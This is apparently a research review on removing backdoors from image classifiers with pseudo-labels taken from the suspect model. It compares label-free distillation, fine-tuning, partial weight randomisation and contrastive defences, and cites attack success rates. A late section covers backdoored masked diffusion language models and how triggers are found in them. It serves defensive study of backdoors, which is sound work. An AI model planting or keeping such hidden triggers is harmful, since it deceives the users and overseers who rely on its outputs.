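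The 90% limit is far above an error rate of 7%, but it depends on the mistakes being spread evenly. When Priebe and colleagues tried noise that always moves a label to the next class, the limit dropped to 50%, because all the wrong labels for a class then go to one other class.

A suspect model's mistakes are even more concentrated, because they depend on the particular image. If the model labels one photograph of a frog as a deer, it will give the same label every time the defender runs it on that image, and it will probably make the same mistake on similar photographs. Repeating the prediction therefore can't produce a majority of correct labels for that image.

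Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, have a measure that makes the difference precise. They call it relative signal strength, and it compares how clearly the noisy labels and the true probabilities favour the top class at a given input:

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \min_{j} \frac{\max_i \tilde{r}_i(x) - \tilde{r}_j(x)}{\max_i r_i(x) - r_j(x)}$$

A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite. If an image certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and its noisy labels fall on the three classes with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the signal strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3. Each label is weak evidence, but the most likely label is still the correct class, so more data will help. If the most likely noisy label is a wrong class, the signal strength is zero.

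For a fixed model that labels images with one clear class each, the measure takes only two values. It is 1 where the model is right and 0 where the model is wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs where it is 0. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the extra error of a classifier trained on such labels settles between

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon$$

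as the number of examples grows. The lower figure applies to every learning method that sees only the noisy labels, and the upper one to a method that simply ignores the noise. With $\varepsilon = 7.24\%$ and ten classes, that is between 6.5% and 7.2%. Collecting more images and labelling them with the same model does not bring either figure down. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion for two classes, with a lower bound proportional to the noise level.

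Human mistakes make a useful comparison. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from real annotators, of which 40.21% were wrong. They estimated that the signal strength was zero for at most about 4% of images, and a simple classifier trained on those labels, using features from a large pre-trained image model, reached 95.71% accuracy. A suspect model that is wrong on 7% of images could therefore be a worse teacher than annotators who are wrong 40% of the time. (The 4% is a conjecture based on the predictions of two trained classifiers, so the comparison is rough.)

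A model can get a whole class wrong in this way. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested a CIFAR-10 model with a clean-label backdoor called SIG, whose trigger is a pattern of faint stripes. Fine-tuning on true labels raised its ACC from 84.49% to 90.47%. Their model with Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor went from 84.55% to 90.38%. A model would start at about this ACC if it got nearly every image of the target class wrong and 94% of the others right, since 0.9 × 94% is 84.6%. That could happen if the attacker had put the trigger on almost every training image in the target class, leaving the model few ordinary examples to learn from. Pang and colleagues put the trigger on 80% of the class in their versions of the two attacks, and ACC stayed above 93%.

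If this explanation is right, the weaker models' pseudo-labels would be wrong for almost every bird, and averaging any number of them would not recover the class.

The bounds describe the worst case, and a student sometimes classifies correctly an image that its teacher got wrong. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) studies models trained on the predictions of earlier copies of themselves. In its simplified mathematical model, a student's prediction for an image is a weighted mix of the label supplied for that image, the average label supplied for images of the same true class, and an even spread over all classes. Each round of distillation moves weight from the image's own label to the class average. The student can then classify a frog mislabelled "deer" as "frog", provided that most other frogs have the right label.

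That gives some hope for isolated mistakes. It helps less where similar images share the mistake, and would make things worse for a class the model nearly always gets wrong. Also, the teacher in that work learned from wrong labels in its training data, whereas a suspect model's errors on new images may have other causes, such as an unusual pose or poor light. It seems safest for a defender to expect clean accuracy near the suspect model's and to treat any improvement as luck.

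### Why copying the model keeps the backdoor

So far the labels look adequate for preserving accuracy. Removing the backdoor is harder, and it doesn't help the defender that the pseudo-labels closely match the model's own behaviour.

A student that starts as an exact copy of the suspect model gets a gradient of zero from that model's soft labels, for the reason given under fine-tuning. More images, a longer run or a larger learning rate make no difference, because the gradient stays at zero. The distillation loss is also zero, its minimum, so the student already meets the defender's training objective perfectly while still having the backdoor.

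Hard pseudo-labels leave a little room. The derivatives with respect to the raw scores have a total size of

$$\sum_k \big|\,p(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = \hat{y}]\,\big| = 2\,\big(1 - p(\hat{y} \mid x)\big)$$

If the model's predicted label has a probability of 0.999, the total is 0.002. Only images that the model classifies with low confidence produce much of a gradient, and training raises that confidence, so their gradients soon shrink too.

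Fine-tuning on true labels can have the same problem. Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model backdoored with the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. They used 5% of the clean training data, with correct labels, for 100 passes. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, while ACC went from 93.44% to 92.48%. In the last convolutional layer, all 512 neurons had very small gradients and most of the weights had barely changed. Neurons closely tied to the backdoor had gradients about as small as the rest. They attribute this to the model already fitting the clean images. In that case, nearly all its hard pseudo-labels would have been correct, and fine-tuning on them would probably have given similar results.

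Training on clean data also changes backdoor neurons very little, whatever the labels. The gradient for a weight depends on how active the neurons it connects are, and Liu and colleagues point out that clean data does not activate backdoor neurons, so their gradients stay close to zero. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a defence based on disturbing neurons, also attributes the failure of ordinary fine-tuning to clean data not activating the backdoor.

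However, fine-tuning on true labels does work in some experiments. Pang and colleagues used it against their own Blended models and reduced the ASR to 5.20%, with the same number of images and passes as Zhu, Wei and colleagues. But Pang and colleagues drew their defence set from test images, which the model had not trained on. The model would have misclassified more of these, so true labels would have changed it more. If this is why fine-tuning worked, true labels help remove the backdoor when the images are new to the model, and pseudo-labels would not provide that benefit. The two experiments also used different network designs and may have differed in learning rate and trigger, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for this explanation.

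Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at where fine-tuning takes the model. They fine-tuned backdoored models on all the clean data and then drew a straight line through the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)$$

At $t = 1$ the model is the fine-tuned one, and larger values of $t$ move it further in the same direction. Between 0 and 1 the loss on clean images fell, but for three of the four attacks the loss on triggered images (measured against the attacker's label) stayed low, so the backdoor still worked. Between 1 and 2 the loss on triggered images rose sharply and the ASR fell, with little harm to performance on clean images, so fine-tuning had moved the model in a useful direction but not far enough.

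Their explanation treats the starting weights as a local minimum of the backdoor loss. Near a minimum the first derivative is zero, so the change in the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling the distance quadruples the rise. The argument is only local, and it allows for flat directions in which the backdoor loss does not rise at all, so distance alone guarantees nothing. It does suggest why labels that keep the model where it is will also keep the backdoor.

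Augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, is one ordinary feature of training that would still slightly change a student that starts as a copy of its teacher. If the teacher labels the original image and the student sees a cropped one, their predictions differ a little and the gradient is no longer zero. The student then learns to treat the crop like the original, which has no obvious connection to the trigger. If both see the same crop, as in Pang and colleagues' algorithm, this effect disappears.

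The other is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Pang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs have a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the effect of a steady push by about ten. With 2,500 images in batches of 256, 100 passes take 1,000 steps. At a constant learning rate, weight decay alone would shrink each weight by

$$1 - (1 - 10 \times 0.01 \times 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 5\%$$

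Scaling all of a layer's weights by the same factor tends not to change which class a classifier scores highest. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analyse the related case of repeatedly retraining a model on its own predictions. This adds no new information about the task, and they trace its effects to a penalty similar to weight decay. A few rounds may reduce over-fitting, but further rounds can lower accuracy.

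### What else can disturb the backdoor?

If the labels cannot remove the backdoor, another part of the defence has to. The labels then only need to restore ordinary classification, which is easier, and the suspect model's own predictions may be good enough for that. Pang and colleagues re-randomise weights to remove the backdoor, while Liu and colleagues use pruning. *PBP* (2024), which deals with classifiers that detect malicious software, adds random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. It reports that without this step, models often converge back to the backdoored behaviour, even when fine-tuned on clean data.

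Zhu, Wei and colleagues use an adversarial disturbance. Before each update, their method looks for a small change $\epsilon$ to the weights $w$ that raises the loss as much as possible. It then updates the original weights with the gradient computed at the changed ones. With $g$ for the ordinary gradient and $T$ for a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, the change is

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T^2 g}{\|T g\|_2}$$

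The constant $\rho$ sets its overall size. The matrix $T$ gives large weights a larger share of it, because the researchers found that neurons with large weights are more often tied to the backdoor.

Their results are good evidence that the disturbance matters more than the labels. Plain fine-tuning and the adversarial version both used correct labels on 5% of the data. Across ten attacks, plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.81%, while the adversarial version left 2.47%. On the Blended model, the ASRs were 82.22% and 4.91%. Average ACC was similar for the two methods, at 91.83% and 92.10%.

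We can also infer from the formula how this method would probably behave with pseudo-labels. Dividing by $\|Tg\|_2$ means that even a tiny gradient produces a full-size disturbance, so confident hard labels should be enough to start the method. Soft labels from an identical teacher would not start it, because $g$ would be exactly zero and the formula would give no direction.

Wei, Liu and Zha build the disturbance into the objective. Their defence moves some of the weights, $\theta_s$, as far as it can from their starting values while keeping the loss on clean images, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$, below a limit $\tau$:

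$$\min_\theta \; -d(\theta_s,\, \theta_{0,s}) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}(\theta) - \tau\big)$$

Here $d$ measures distance and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for going over the limit. A further constraint on the size of the weights stops the method from increasing the distance just by scaling them. The method uses the labels only to compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$. With pseudo-labels, the defender would look for a model that is far from the original but still agrees with it on trigger-free images. This seems a natural use for pseudo-labels, since the method requires agreement without rewarding closeness to the original model.

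The disturbance can also come from the inputs. *TMT* (2026) repairs robot controllers that choose actions from camera images and written instructions. The student starts as an exact copy of the backdoored teacher, and its loss has two parts:

$$\|\pi_{\text{student}}(o) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o)\|^2 + \|\pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde{o}) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o)\|^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the action that a controller chooses, $o$ is an ordinary view and $\tilde{o}$ is the matching view with the trigger. The written instruction is the same in both, so it is omitted. At the start, the first part and its gradient are both zero, so all the movement comes from the second part. The teacher's own output on the ordinary view is the label for the triggered view. This self-labelling opposes the backdoor, but only because the defender has triggered inputs to label.

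### The two costs of a wrong label

A wrong pseudo-label can lower clean accuracy or help the backdoor survive. Defenders need to track these two effects separately, because perfect labels can keep clean accuracy high without weakening the backdoor. The table shows the results of fine-tuning on 2,500 correctly labelled images alongside the number of mistakes that pseudo-labels would have contained. LC is Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack.

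| Suspect model | Expected wrong pseudo-labels in 2,500 | ACC before and after fine-tuning on true labels | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch (Pang and colleagues) | 181 | 92.76% → 92.55% | 99.93% → 9.70% |
| CIFAR-10, LC (Pang and colleagues) | 137 | 94.51% → 93.49% | 99.55% → 97.14% |
| GTSRB, patch (Pang and colleagues) | 70 | 97.22% → 99.80% | 100% → 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, SIG (Zhu, Wei and colleagues) | 388 | 84.49% → 90.47% | 97.87% → 5.74% |

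On the traffic signs, true labels corrected nearly all of the model's mistakes but left the backdoor intact, so a defender who checked only accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

A defender who uses pseudo-labels instead of correct labels mostly misses out on an improvement in accuracy. The defender would have missed about 2.6 percentage points on the traffic signs and 6 on the SIG model. In the two CIFAR-10 models from Pang and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly even with correct labels, so there was no improvement to miss.

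The second problem arises mainly when the wrong label is the target class. Pang and colleagues found signs of this. Their label-free method reduced the ASR of the patch backdoor to 3.0% when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but only to 19.3% when 20% were. They suggest that heavy poisoning biases the model towards the target class even on ordinary inputs, and that the student inherits the bias.

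At that poisoning rate the suspect model's ACC was 88.6%, so about 285 of 2,500 hard labels would be wrong. If the mistakes were spread evenly across the classes, only about 28 would be for the target class, but a bias towards that class could raise the number considerably without changing ACC. Soft labels, which Pang and colleagues used here, could pass on the bias even through correctly classified images, by giving the target class slightly too much probability each time.

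A second version of the attack sends different classes to different targets, so the suspect model has no single target class to over-predict. With this version, the remaining ASR rose only from 7.2% to 9.9% when the poisoned share doubled. That fits the explanation, although a direct test would be to count how often the suspect model wrongly predicts the target class on trigger-free images.

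## How do defences without true labels compare with those that have them?

If something other than the labels removes the backdoor, a defence that takes its labels from the suspect model should do about as well as one that uses true labels. The most detailed evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who compared their label-free method with six defences that used true labels and concluded that it performed about as well as the best of them. Their results mostly support this conclusion for removing the backdoor, but less clearly for keeping accuracy. We cannot tell from this comparison how much the labels contributed, because the methods also differ in other ways.

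### An earlier version of the idea

*Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation* (Yoshida and Fujino, 2020) describes a defence in which the user of a backdoored model distils it with clean unlabelled data. Yoshida and Fujino argue that the student learns ordinary classification but not the backdoor, because clean data does not activate the backdoor. They report that the distilled model performed as well as a model without a backdoor. Pang and colleagues' later method has the same central idea, and they make the same argument for it. They present it as the first backdoor defence to use unlabelled data and do not cite the earlier paper.

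In a conference paper from the same year, *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, they also used the distilled model to find poisoned images. A defender who has the training set can run the suspect model and the distilled model on it and compare their predictions. For an image of a frog with the patch, the suspect model predicts "bird" and the distilled model should predict "frog", so the disagreement suggests that the image is poisoned.

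The claim to be first is therefore wrong about the basic idea, but Pang and colleagues contributed the partly randomised student and a broad comparison with labelled defences.

### How much of the model to randomise

The algorithm that builds the partly randomised student gives each layer $l$ its own ratio $\delta_l$. For every weight in the layer, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and replaces the weight if the number is below $\delta_l$:

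$$W_l^{\text{student}} = (1-m_l)\odot W_l^{\text{suspect}} + m_l \odot W_l^{\text{random}}$$

The mask $m_l$ is 1 for the weights that the algorithm replaces and 0 for those it keeps. ResNet-18, the network in these experiments, has a first convolutional layer, eight blocks of layers and a final classification layer. Pang and colleagues replaced 1% of the weights in the first layer and the first two blocks, then 3%, 9% and 27% in the next three pairs of blocks, and 10% in the final layer. Overall, they replaced about 20% of the weights. Most of the replaced weights are in the last two blocks, which hold about three-quarters of the network's weights.

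The student then trains for 100 passes on the distillation loss.

The researchers made the ratios rise with depth based on plots of the models' internal representations. Randomising only the early layers spread apart images of the same class, while randomising only the late layers left each class together and partly broke the link between the trigger and the target class.

They also compared three ways of spreading the same total amount of randomness across the network on CIFAR-10:

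| Where the random weights are | Mean ASR | Mean ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Same ratio in every layer | 3.87% | 91.39% |
| More in the early layers | 2.11% | 86.30% |
| More in the late layers (the method they chose) | 3.74% | 91.59% |

The chosen scheme is barely better than using the same ratio everywhere. Concentrating the randomness in the early layers removes slightly more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by about five points, and 2,500 images are not enough to restore it.

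Pang and colleagues describe their ratios as tuned and justify them with plots that include triggered images, which a real defender would not have. If a uniform ratio works nearly as well, the exact settings probably matter little, which is reassuring for a defender who has to choose them.

### Results against six labelled defences

The main experiments cover six attacks. Four change the labels of the poisoned images: the patch, Blended, IAB (whose trigger differs from image to image) and WaNet (which slightly warps the image). The other two, LC and SIG, are clean-label attacks. For each attack, Pang and colleagues trained 14 models with different target classes and random seeds, which makes 84 suspect models per dataset. Every defence received 2,500 trigger-free images, and the six labelled defences, unlike the new method, also received the true labels.

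Five of the labelled defences are fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and I-BAU. The sixth, Mode Connectivity Repair, connects the weights of the suspect model to those of a fine-tuned copy by a curved path along which the loss stays low. It then uses a model from partway along the path.

The supplement adds an experiment on ten ImageNet classes, with only the patch, IAB, SIG and WaNet attacks. Each cell below gives the mean ASR followed by the mean ACC.

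| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.18% / 92.74% | 97.48% / 97.91% | 97.6% / 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.31% / 91.98% | 54.87% / 99.81% | 1.7% / 77.1% |
| Fine-Pruning | 22.55% / 92.25% | 51.82% / 99.72% | 32.3% / 76.8% |
| Mode Connectivity Repair | 3.04% / 87.69% | 27.19% / 99.68% | 9.4% / 75.7% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.56% / 90.14% | 16.29% / 95.84% | 96.9% / 75.1% |
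| Neural Attention Distillation | 11.26% / 91.82% | 31.83% / 99.83% | 1.6% / 77.8% |
| I-BAU | 10.47% / 91.19% | 5.27% / 99.75% | 1.3% / 71.1% |
| Distillation without labels | 3.74% / 91.59% | 0.54% / 97.05% | 2.4% / 78.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the label-free method beats only I-BAU on both accuracy and ASR. Two labelled defences reach a lower ASR but lose more accuracy, and three keep slightly more accuracy but have a much higher ASR. "On a par" is a fair description of these results. On the traffic signs, the label-free method has the lowest ASR, but its accuracy is clearly below that of most labelled defences.

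The CIFAR-10 means depend heavily on one attack, LC. Against it, the remaining ASR was 97.14% for fine-tuning, 60.23% for Fine-Pruning and 52.74% for Neural Attention Distillation, compared with 1.81% for the label-free method. Without LC, the ranking of the last two defences would reverse, with a mean ASR of about 3.0% for Neural Attention Distillation and about 4.1% for the label-free method. Their accuracy would be nearly equal.

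Pang and colleagues suggest that the distortions LC adds to its poisoned images make it hard for a model fine-tuned on a few examples to relearn the link between ordinary images and the target class. All three defences that did badly include a fine-tuning stage and keep most of the suspect model's weights. Their failure may be due more to those weights than to the labels, which were all correct.

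WaNet gave the opposite result. The label-free method left an ASR of 9.86%, while five of the labelled defences got it below 2%.

The ranking also changes with the amount of poison. The following figures are for the patch attack on CIFAR-10, with a single target class:

| Share of training images poisoned | Fine-tuning | Neural Attention Distillation | I-BAU | Distillation without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
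| 1% | 83.5% | 79.9% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 19.3% |

Distillation without labels works far better than fine-tuning on true labels with 1% poison, but with 20% it does worse than every labelled defence except Fine-Pruning, which is not shown here and left an ASR of 89.6%. If the 19.3% ASR comes from the suspect model's bias towards the target class, true labels would not pass that bias on. In that case, this result is the best sign in the experiments that correct labels can help remove a backdoor as well as preserve accuracy. An attacker can choose the amount of poison and may well use little to avoid notice.

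I-BAU's results are irregular, so small differences are hard to interpret. Pang and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds instead of the usual 5 so that every defence had the same length of training. It is unclear whether this helped or harmed I-BAU.

### Can more images make up for missing labels?

A defender who skips the labelling could put that effort into collecting more images. Pang and colleagues gave their method 5,000 unlabelled images instead of 2,500. On CIFAR-10, mean ACC rose from 91.59% to 92.11%, higher than fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation reached with 2,500 labelled images. On GTSRB, it rose from 97.05% to 98.16%, slightly above the suspect model's accuracy.

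Mean ASR rose slightly, though, from 3.74% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54% to 1.26% on GTSRB. Most of the increase on CIFAR-10 came from WaNet, whose ASR rose from 9.86% to 16.67%, and most of the increase on GTSRB came from SIG, whose ASR rose from 1.59% to 6.31%. A student that copies its teacher on more images may also copy more of the teacher's response to patterns that resemble the trigger, but the averages don't show whether that happened here. Even so, a defender should not assume that more unlabelled data always makes the model safer.

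### The cost in accuracy

On traffic signs, the lack of true labels seems to have lowered accuracy. The model repaired with I-BAU had an accuracy of 99.75% and the one repaired with the label-free method 97.05%, so they would misread about 3 and 30 signs in 1,000 respectively, a large difference for a driver.

The 2.7-point gap has two parts. The label-free method lost 0.86 points compared with the suspect model, and doubling the number of images recovered this loss. I-BAU gained 1.84 points over the suspect model, and no amount of copying that model would reliably produce the same gain.

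This probably overstates how much true labels help most defenders. Pang and colleagues split GTSRB's test set into a defence set of 5,000 images and a new test set. GTSRB contains about 30 video frames of each physical sign. If the split was random, frames of the same sign would have been in both sets, and a defence with true labels could have learned the correct label for a sign it was later tested on. Labelled photographs of other signs might help a defender less.

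True labels also do not guarantee the gain. Adversarial Neuron Pruning used them but scored 95.84%, below the label-free method. It only removes neurons, so it can learn little from the labels.

On CIFAR-10, every defence that used true labels ended with lower accuracy than the suspect model, so the label-free method missed hardly any gain by not having them. It finished 0.39 points behind fine-tuning.

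On the ImageNet classes, the label-free method had the highest accuracy, at 78.9%, and was the only one to finish above the suspect models' average. Fine-tuning on true labels lowered accuracy by a point. The lack of labels should have done the most harm on these classes, because the suspect models were wrong on about 22% of the test images, three times the error rate on CIFAR-10.

Chance could explain some of this. Every accuracy that Pang and colleagues report for the individual attacks is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests one model per attack and 500 test images. The 1.1-point lead over Neural Attention Distillation would then be five or six images per model. Even so, the results don't show the large drop in accuracy that one might expect from a 22% error rate. Soft labels may be part of the reason, because they include the probability the suspect model gives each class, not just its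 top prediction. If the model gives a misclassified dog a probability of 0.5 for "wolf" and 0.4 for "dog", the student is still trained to give "dog" a high probability.

### Soft and hard pseudo-labels

Pang and colleagues tested what soft labels contribute by running the same defence on CIFAR-10 with hard labels. They started the student with the same share of random weights but trained it with cross-entropy.

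| Attack | Soft: ASR / ACC | Hard: ASR / ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.00% / 92.15% | 3.37% / 91.16% |
| Blended | 4.90% / 93.16% | 5.14% / 92.09% |
| IAB | 1.96% / 86.42% | 1.64% / 85.31% |
| LC | 1.81% / 93.17% | 1.86% / 92.05% |
| SIG | 0.91% / 92.58% | 1.42% / 91.61% |
| WaNet | 9.86% / 92.05% | 3.16% / 90.75% |
| Mean | 3.74% / 91.59% | 2.77% / 90.50% |

They call the two versions comparable and attribute this to the suspect model's high accuracy, which means most of its hard labels match the true ones.

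Hard labels have the lower mean ASR only because of WaNet. Over the other five attacks, the mean is 2.5% for soft labels and 2.7% for hard ones. Soft labels also give accuracy 1.0 to 1.3 points higher on every attack. Both versions use the same model's predictions, so the soft labels are no more correct than the hard ones, but they include information about the less likely classes.

The hard-label version removed the backdoor from nearly all the models, even though about 7% of its labels were wrong and it had no soft probabilities. The wrong labels evidently did not preserve the backdoor. It is harder to say how much they reduced accuracy, because nobody trained the same student on true labels.

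### The missing experiment

The label-free method differs from labelled defences in more than its labels. Fine-tuning, for example, uses true labels, keeps all the suspect model's weights and trains with cross-entropy, while the label-free method uses pseudo-labels, randomises about 20% of the weights and trains with the distillation loss. If the label-free method performs better, the randomised weights may be the reason, and it might have performed better still with true labels.

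A proper test would change only the labels. The hard-label version comes close to providing one, because it also uses cross-entropy. Placing it next to ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 shows what is missing:

| Student's starting weights | True labels | Suspect model's hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| All from the suspect model | ASR 21.31%, ACC 91.98% | No published result |
| About 20% random | No published result | ASR 2.77%, ACC 90.50% |

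The two known results are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both labels and starting weights. Filling the bottom-left cell would show directly how much this defence gains from true labels. This would need no new data, because the benchmark already includes those labels. Filling the top-right cell would show whether pseudo-labels can remove a backdoor without any randomisation.

The mathematics of fine-tuning suggests two predictions. In the bottom row, the ASR should be about the same with either kind of label, though true labels might recover some accuracy. In the top row, hard pseudo-labels should leave at least as much of the backdoor as true labels do, because fine-tuning on them should change the model even less. The bias towards the target class under heavy poisoning could make the first prediction wrong.

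The missing results are not in the paper or its supplement, and they do not appear to have been published since. *Removing Backdoor Behaviors with Unlabeled Data*, a workshop version of the work, argues only that labels "may not be necessary", and the evidence supports little more than that.

Other experiments with pseudo-labels provide limited evidence on this question. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with a model trained on a poisoned fifth of CIFAR-10, which had an ACC of 81.45% and an ASR of 100%. They then used self-training on the remaining images, which had no trigger. In self-training, a model labels new images, retrains on those it is most confident about, and repeats this with a larger share of the images each time. The ASR fell to 0.81%, while ACC fell only to 80.06%.

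The original model's accuracy was 81.45%, so it would have mislabelled more than 7,000 of the roughly 40,000 new images. This makes the experiment a harsher test of wrong labels than the others, which used 2,500 images. The result supports the view that a model's mistakes on trigger-free images need not pass on the backdoor. The algorithm that Pal and colleagues set out in full ends by training a new model from scratch on the pseudo-labelled images. If they did the same here, the new model kept none of the suspect model's weights, which would explain why the backdoor disappeared so completely. They ran no version with true labels either, and their defender had far more images than most purification methods assume.

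A mixed approach removes the backdoor with a few true labels and improves accuracy with pseudo-labels. In *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) first repaired models using correctly labelled images equal in number to 5% of the clean training data. They trained the earlier layers to match the deepest layer's attention maps, which reduced mean ASR from nearly 100% to 4.49%. They then discarded the labels of the poisoned training set and used the model to relabel the images, keeping a predicted label only when its probability was above a threshold. The model predicted each label from a lightly altered version of the image and was trained on a heavily altered one. This reduced the ASR to 1.89% and left accuracy 4.43% higher than before the repair.

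Here the pseudo-labels helped improve accuracy and remove the backdoor, but they came from a model that was already largely free of it. The second stage also gave the defence much more data. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that pseudo-labels can supplement true labels well, but leave open whether they can replace them.

### Defences that use neither kind of label

Some defences avoid wrong pseudo-labels by not using class labels. *Rethinking the Necessity of Labels in Backdoor Removal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes Contrastive Backdoor Defense. This method repairs a backbone, the part of a network that turns images into features and that others reuse for their own tasks.

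The method replaces the classification loss with a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for giving two altered copies of one image similar features, and different images different ones. In its common form, with $h$ for the features of one copy, $h^+$ for those of its twin and $s$ for a measure of similarity, it is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(h, h^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(h, h_j)/\tau\big)}$$

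The sum runs over the twin and the copies of other images, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss focuses on the most similar ones. The loss is low when $h$ is much closer to its twin than to any copy of another image. Computing it requires knowing which copies came from the same image, but not what the image shows.

The defence then works like I-BAU, except that its search pushes the features of a frog image away from those of the image's twin instead of away from the label "frog". Xiong and colleagues found that these changed images resemble images with the trigger, so fine-tuning against them also removes the backdoor.

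The reported results for contrastive defences without labels are comparable to, or better than, those for defences with labels on several backbones. Some of these backbones were trained without labels, so they have no classes to predict and cannot supply pseudo-labels. A contrastive defence can therefore be used on more models than distillation from class probabilities. Anyone who builds a classifier on the clean backbone still needs labels for that task, but the defence itself requires no additional labelling.

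*Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) combines a contrastive loss with trigger inversion. The defender first reconstructs a trigger and adds it to ordinary images. The defender then pairs the features of two ordinary images, or of one ordinary image and one with the reconstructed trigger. Training on these pairs moves the ordinary and triggered features further apart. Finally, the defender removes the neurons that respond most differently to the two kinds of pair. Removing about 1% of the neurons is enough, which would be about 48 of the 4,810 neurons in the ResNet-18 that Wu and Wang described.

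*Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* criticises earlier pruning methods for needing labelled clean data, and none of the steps it describes requires a true class. The defender uses a reconstructed trigger, rather than labels, to identify the behaviour to remove. If the reconstruction is poor, the contrastive pairs will separate the wrong features, and correct labels would not fix that. The paper reports better results than existing methods on several benchmarks.

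Both contrastive methods show that a defence can work without an annotator. They are less relevant to pseudo-labels because they never use the suspect model to classify images.

### Comparisons since 2023

Labelled defences have improved since Pang and colleagues ran their tests. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) evaluates five purification methods, none of them label-free. Only two, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and I-BAU, were in the 2023 comparison. The others are BTI-DBF, FST (a fine-tuning method) and the adversarial fine-tuning of Zhu, Wei and colleagues.

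Published results vary too much between experiments to compare newer defences with the 3.74% for distillation without labels. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and found a mean ASR of 50.33% and an accuracy loss of 10.44 points, while Pang and colleagues had measured 10.47% and a loss of about 1.6 points. For Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the 2024 paper reports an ASR of 13.96%, and Pang and colleagues report 1.56%. The attacks and the clean data differed, and either could account for the gap. The 2024 paper's own labelled defence reached a mean ASR of 1.23% and raised accuracy by 0.66 points, but the label-free method might do better or worse than that under the same conditions.

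Lee and colleagues, who designed a backdoor attack, write that distillation on clean data inevitably erases artificial triggers, so their own attack uses natural ones. This supports the case for label-free distillation against patches and similar patterns. However, it applies to students that learn the task from the distillation data, so it is less reassuring about a student that starts with 80% of the suspect model's weights.

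Some recent defences avoid labels but need something just as hard to obtain. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tests distillation on models that sort images into groups without labels. The student starts from the poisoned model and learns from a small set of clean, unlabelled images, but its teacher is a separate model trained without any poisoned data. A defender who had such a model for the same task could often use it in place of the poisoned one.

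*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to the original idea. It presents a defence for language models that write by filling in many blanked-out words at once. A frozen copy of the backdoored model answers 512 clean prompts, and a student model is trained to match its answers, without any human labels. Across 40 combinations of models and attacks, mean ASR fell from 95% to 1%, with little loss of performance on ordinary prompts.

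The defence needs to find the trigger first. It blanks out each word of a prompt in turn and gives it the score

$$\text{suspicion} = \text{influence} \times \frac{m}{m + c}$$

Influence measures how much the model's predicted answer changes when the word is removed. The model assigns the missing word probability $c$ given the rest of the prompt and $m$ when the whole prompt is blank. A word scores highly if it strongly affects the answer but does not fit its surroundings. The highest-scoring word was the trigger more than 99% of the time.

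A student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher has nothing to learn from it. Knowing the trigger solves this problem by giving the student a specific behaviour to change, and the model's own answers to clean prompts provide the behaviour to replace it with. The two attacks in these tests had survived fine-tuning on clean data, so the good results probably depend more on knowing the trigger than on where the labels came from. Wang and colleagues find the trigger by checking prompts as they arrive, so the repair can start only after someone has used the backdoor.

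## Does it still work on unfamiliar data and other kinds of model?

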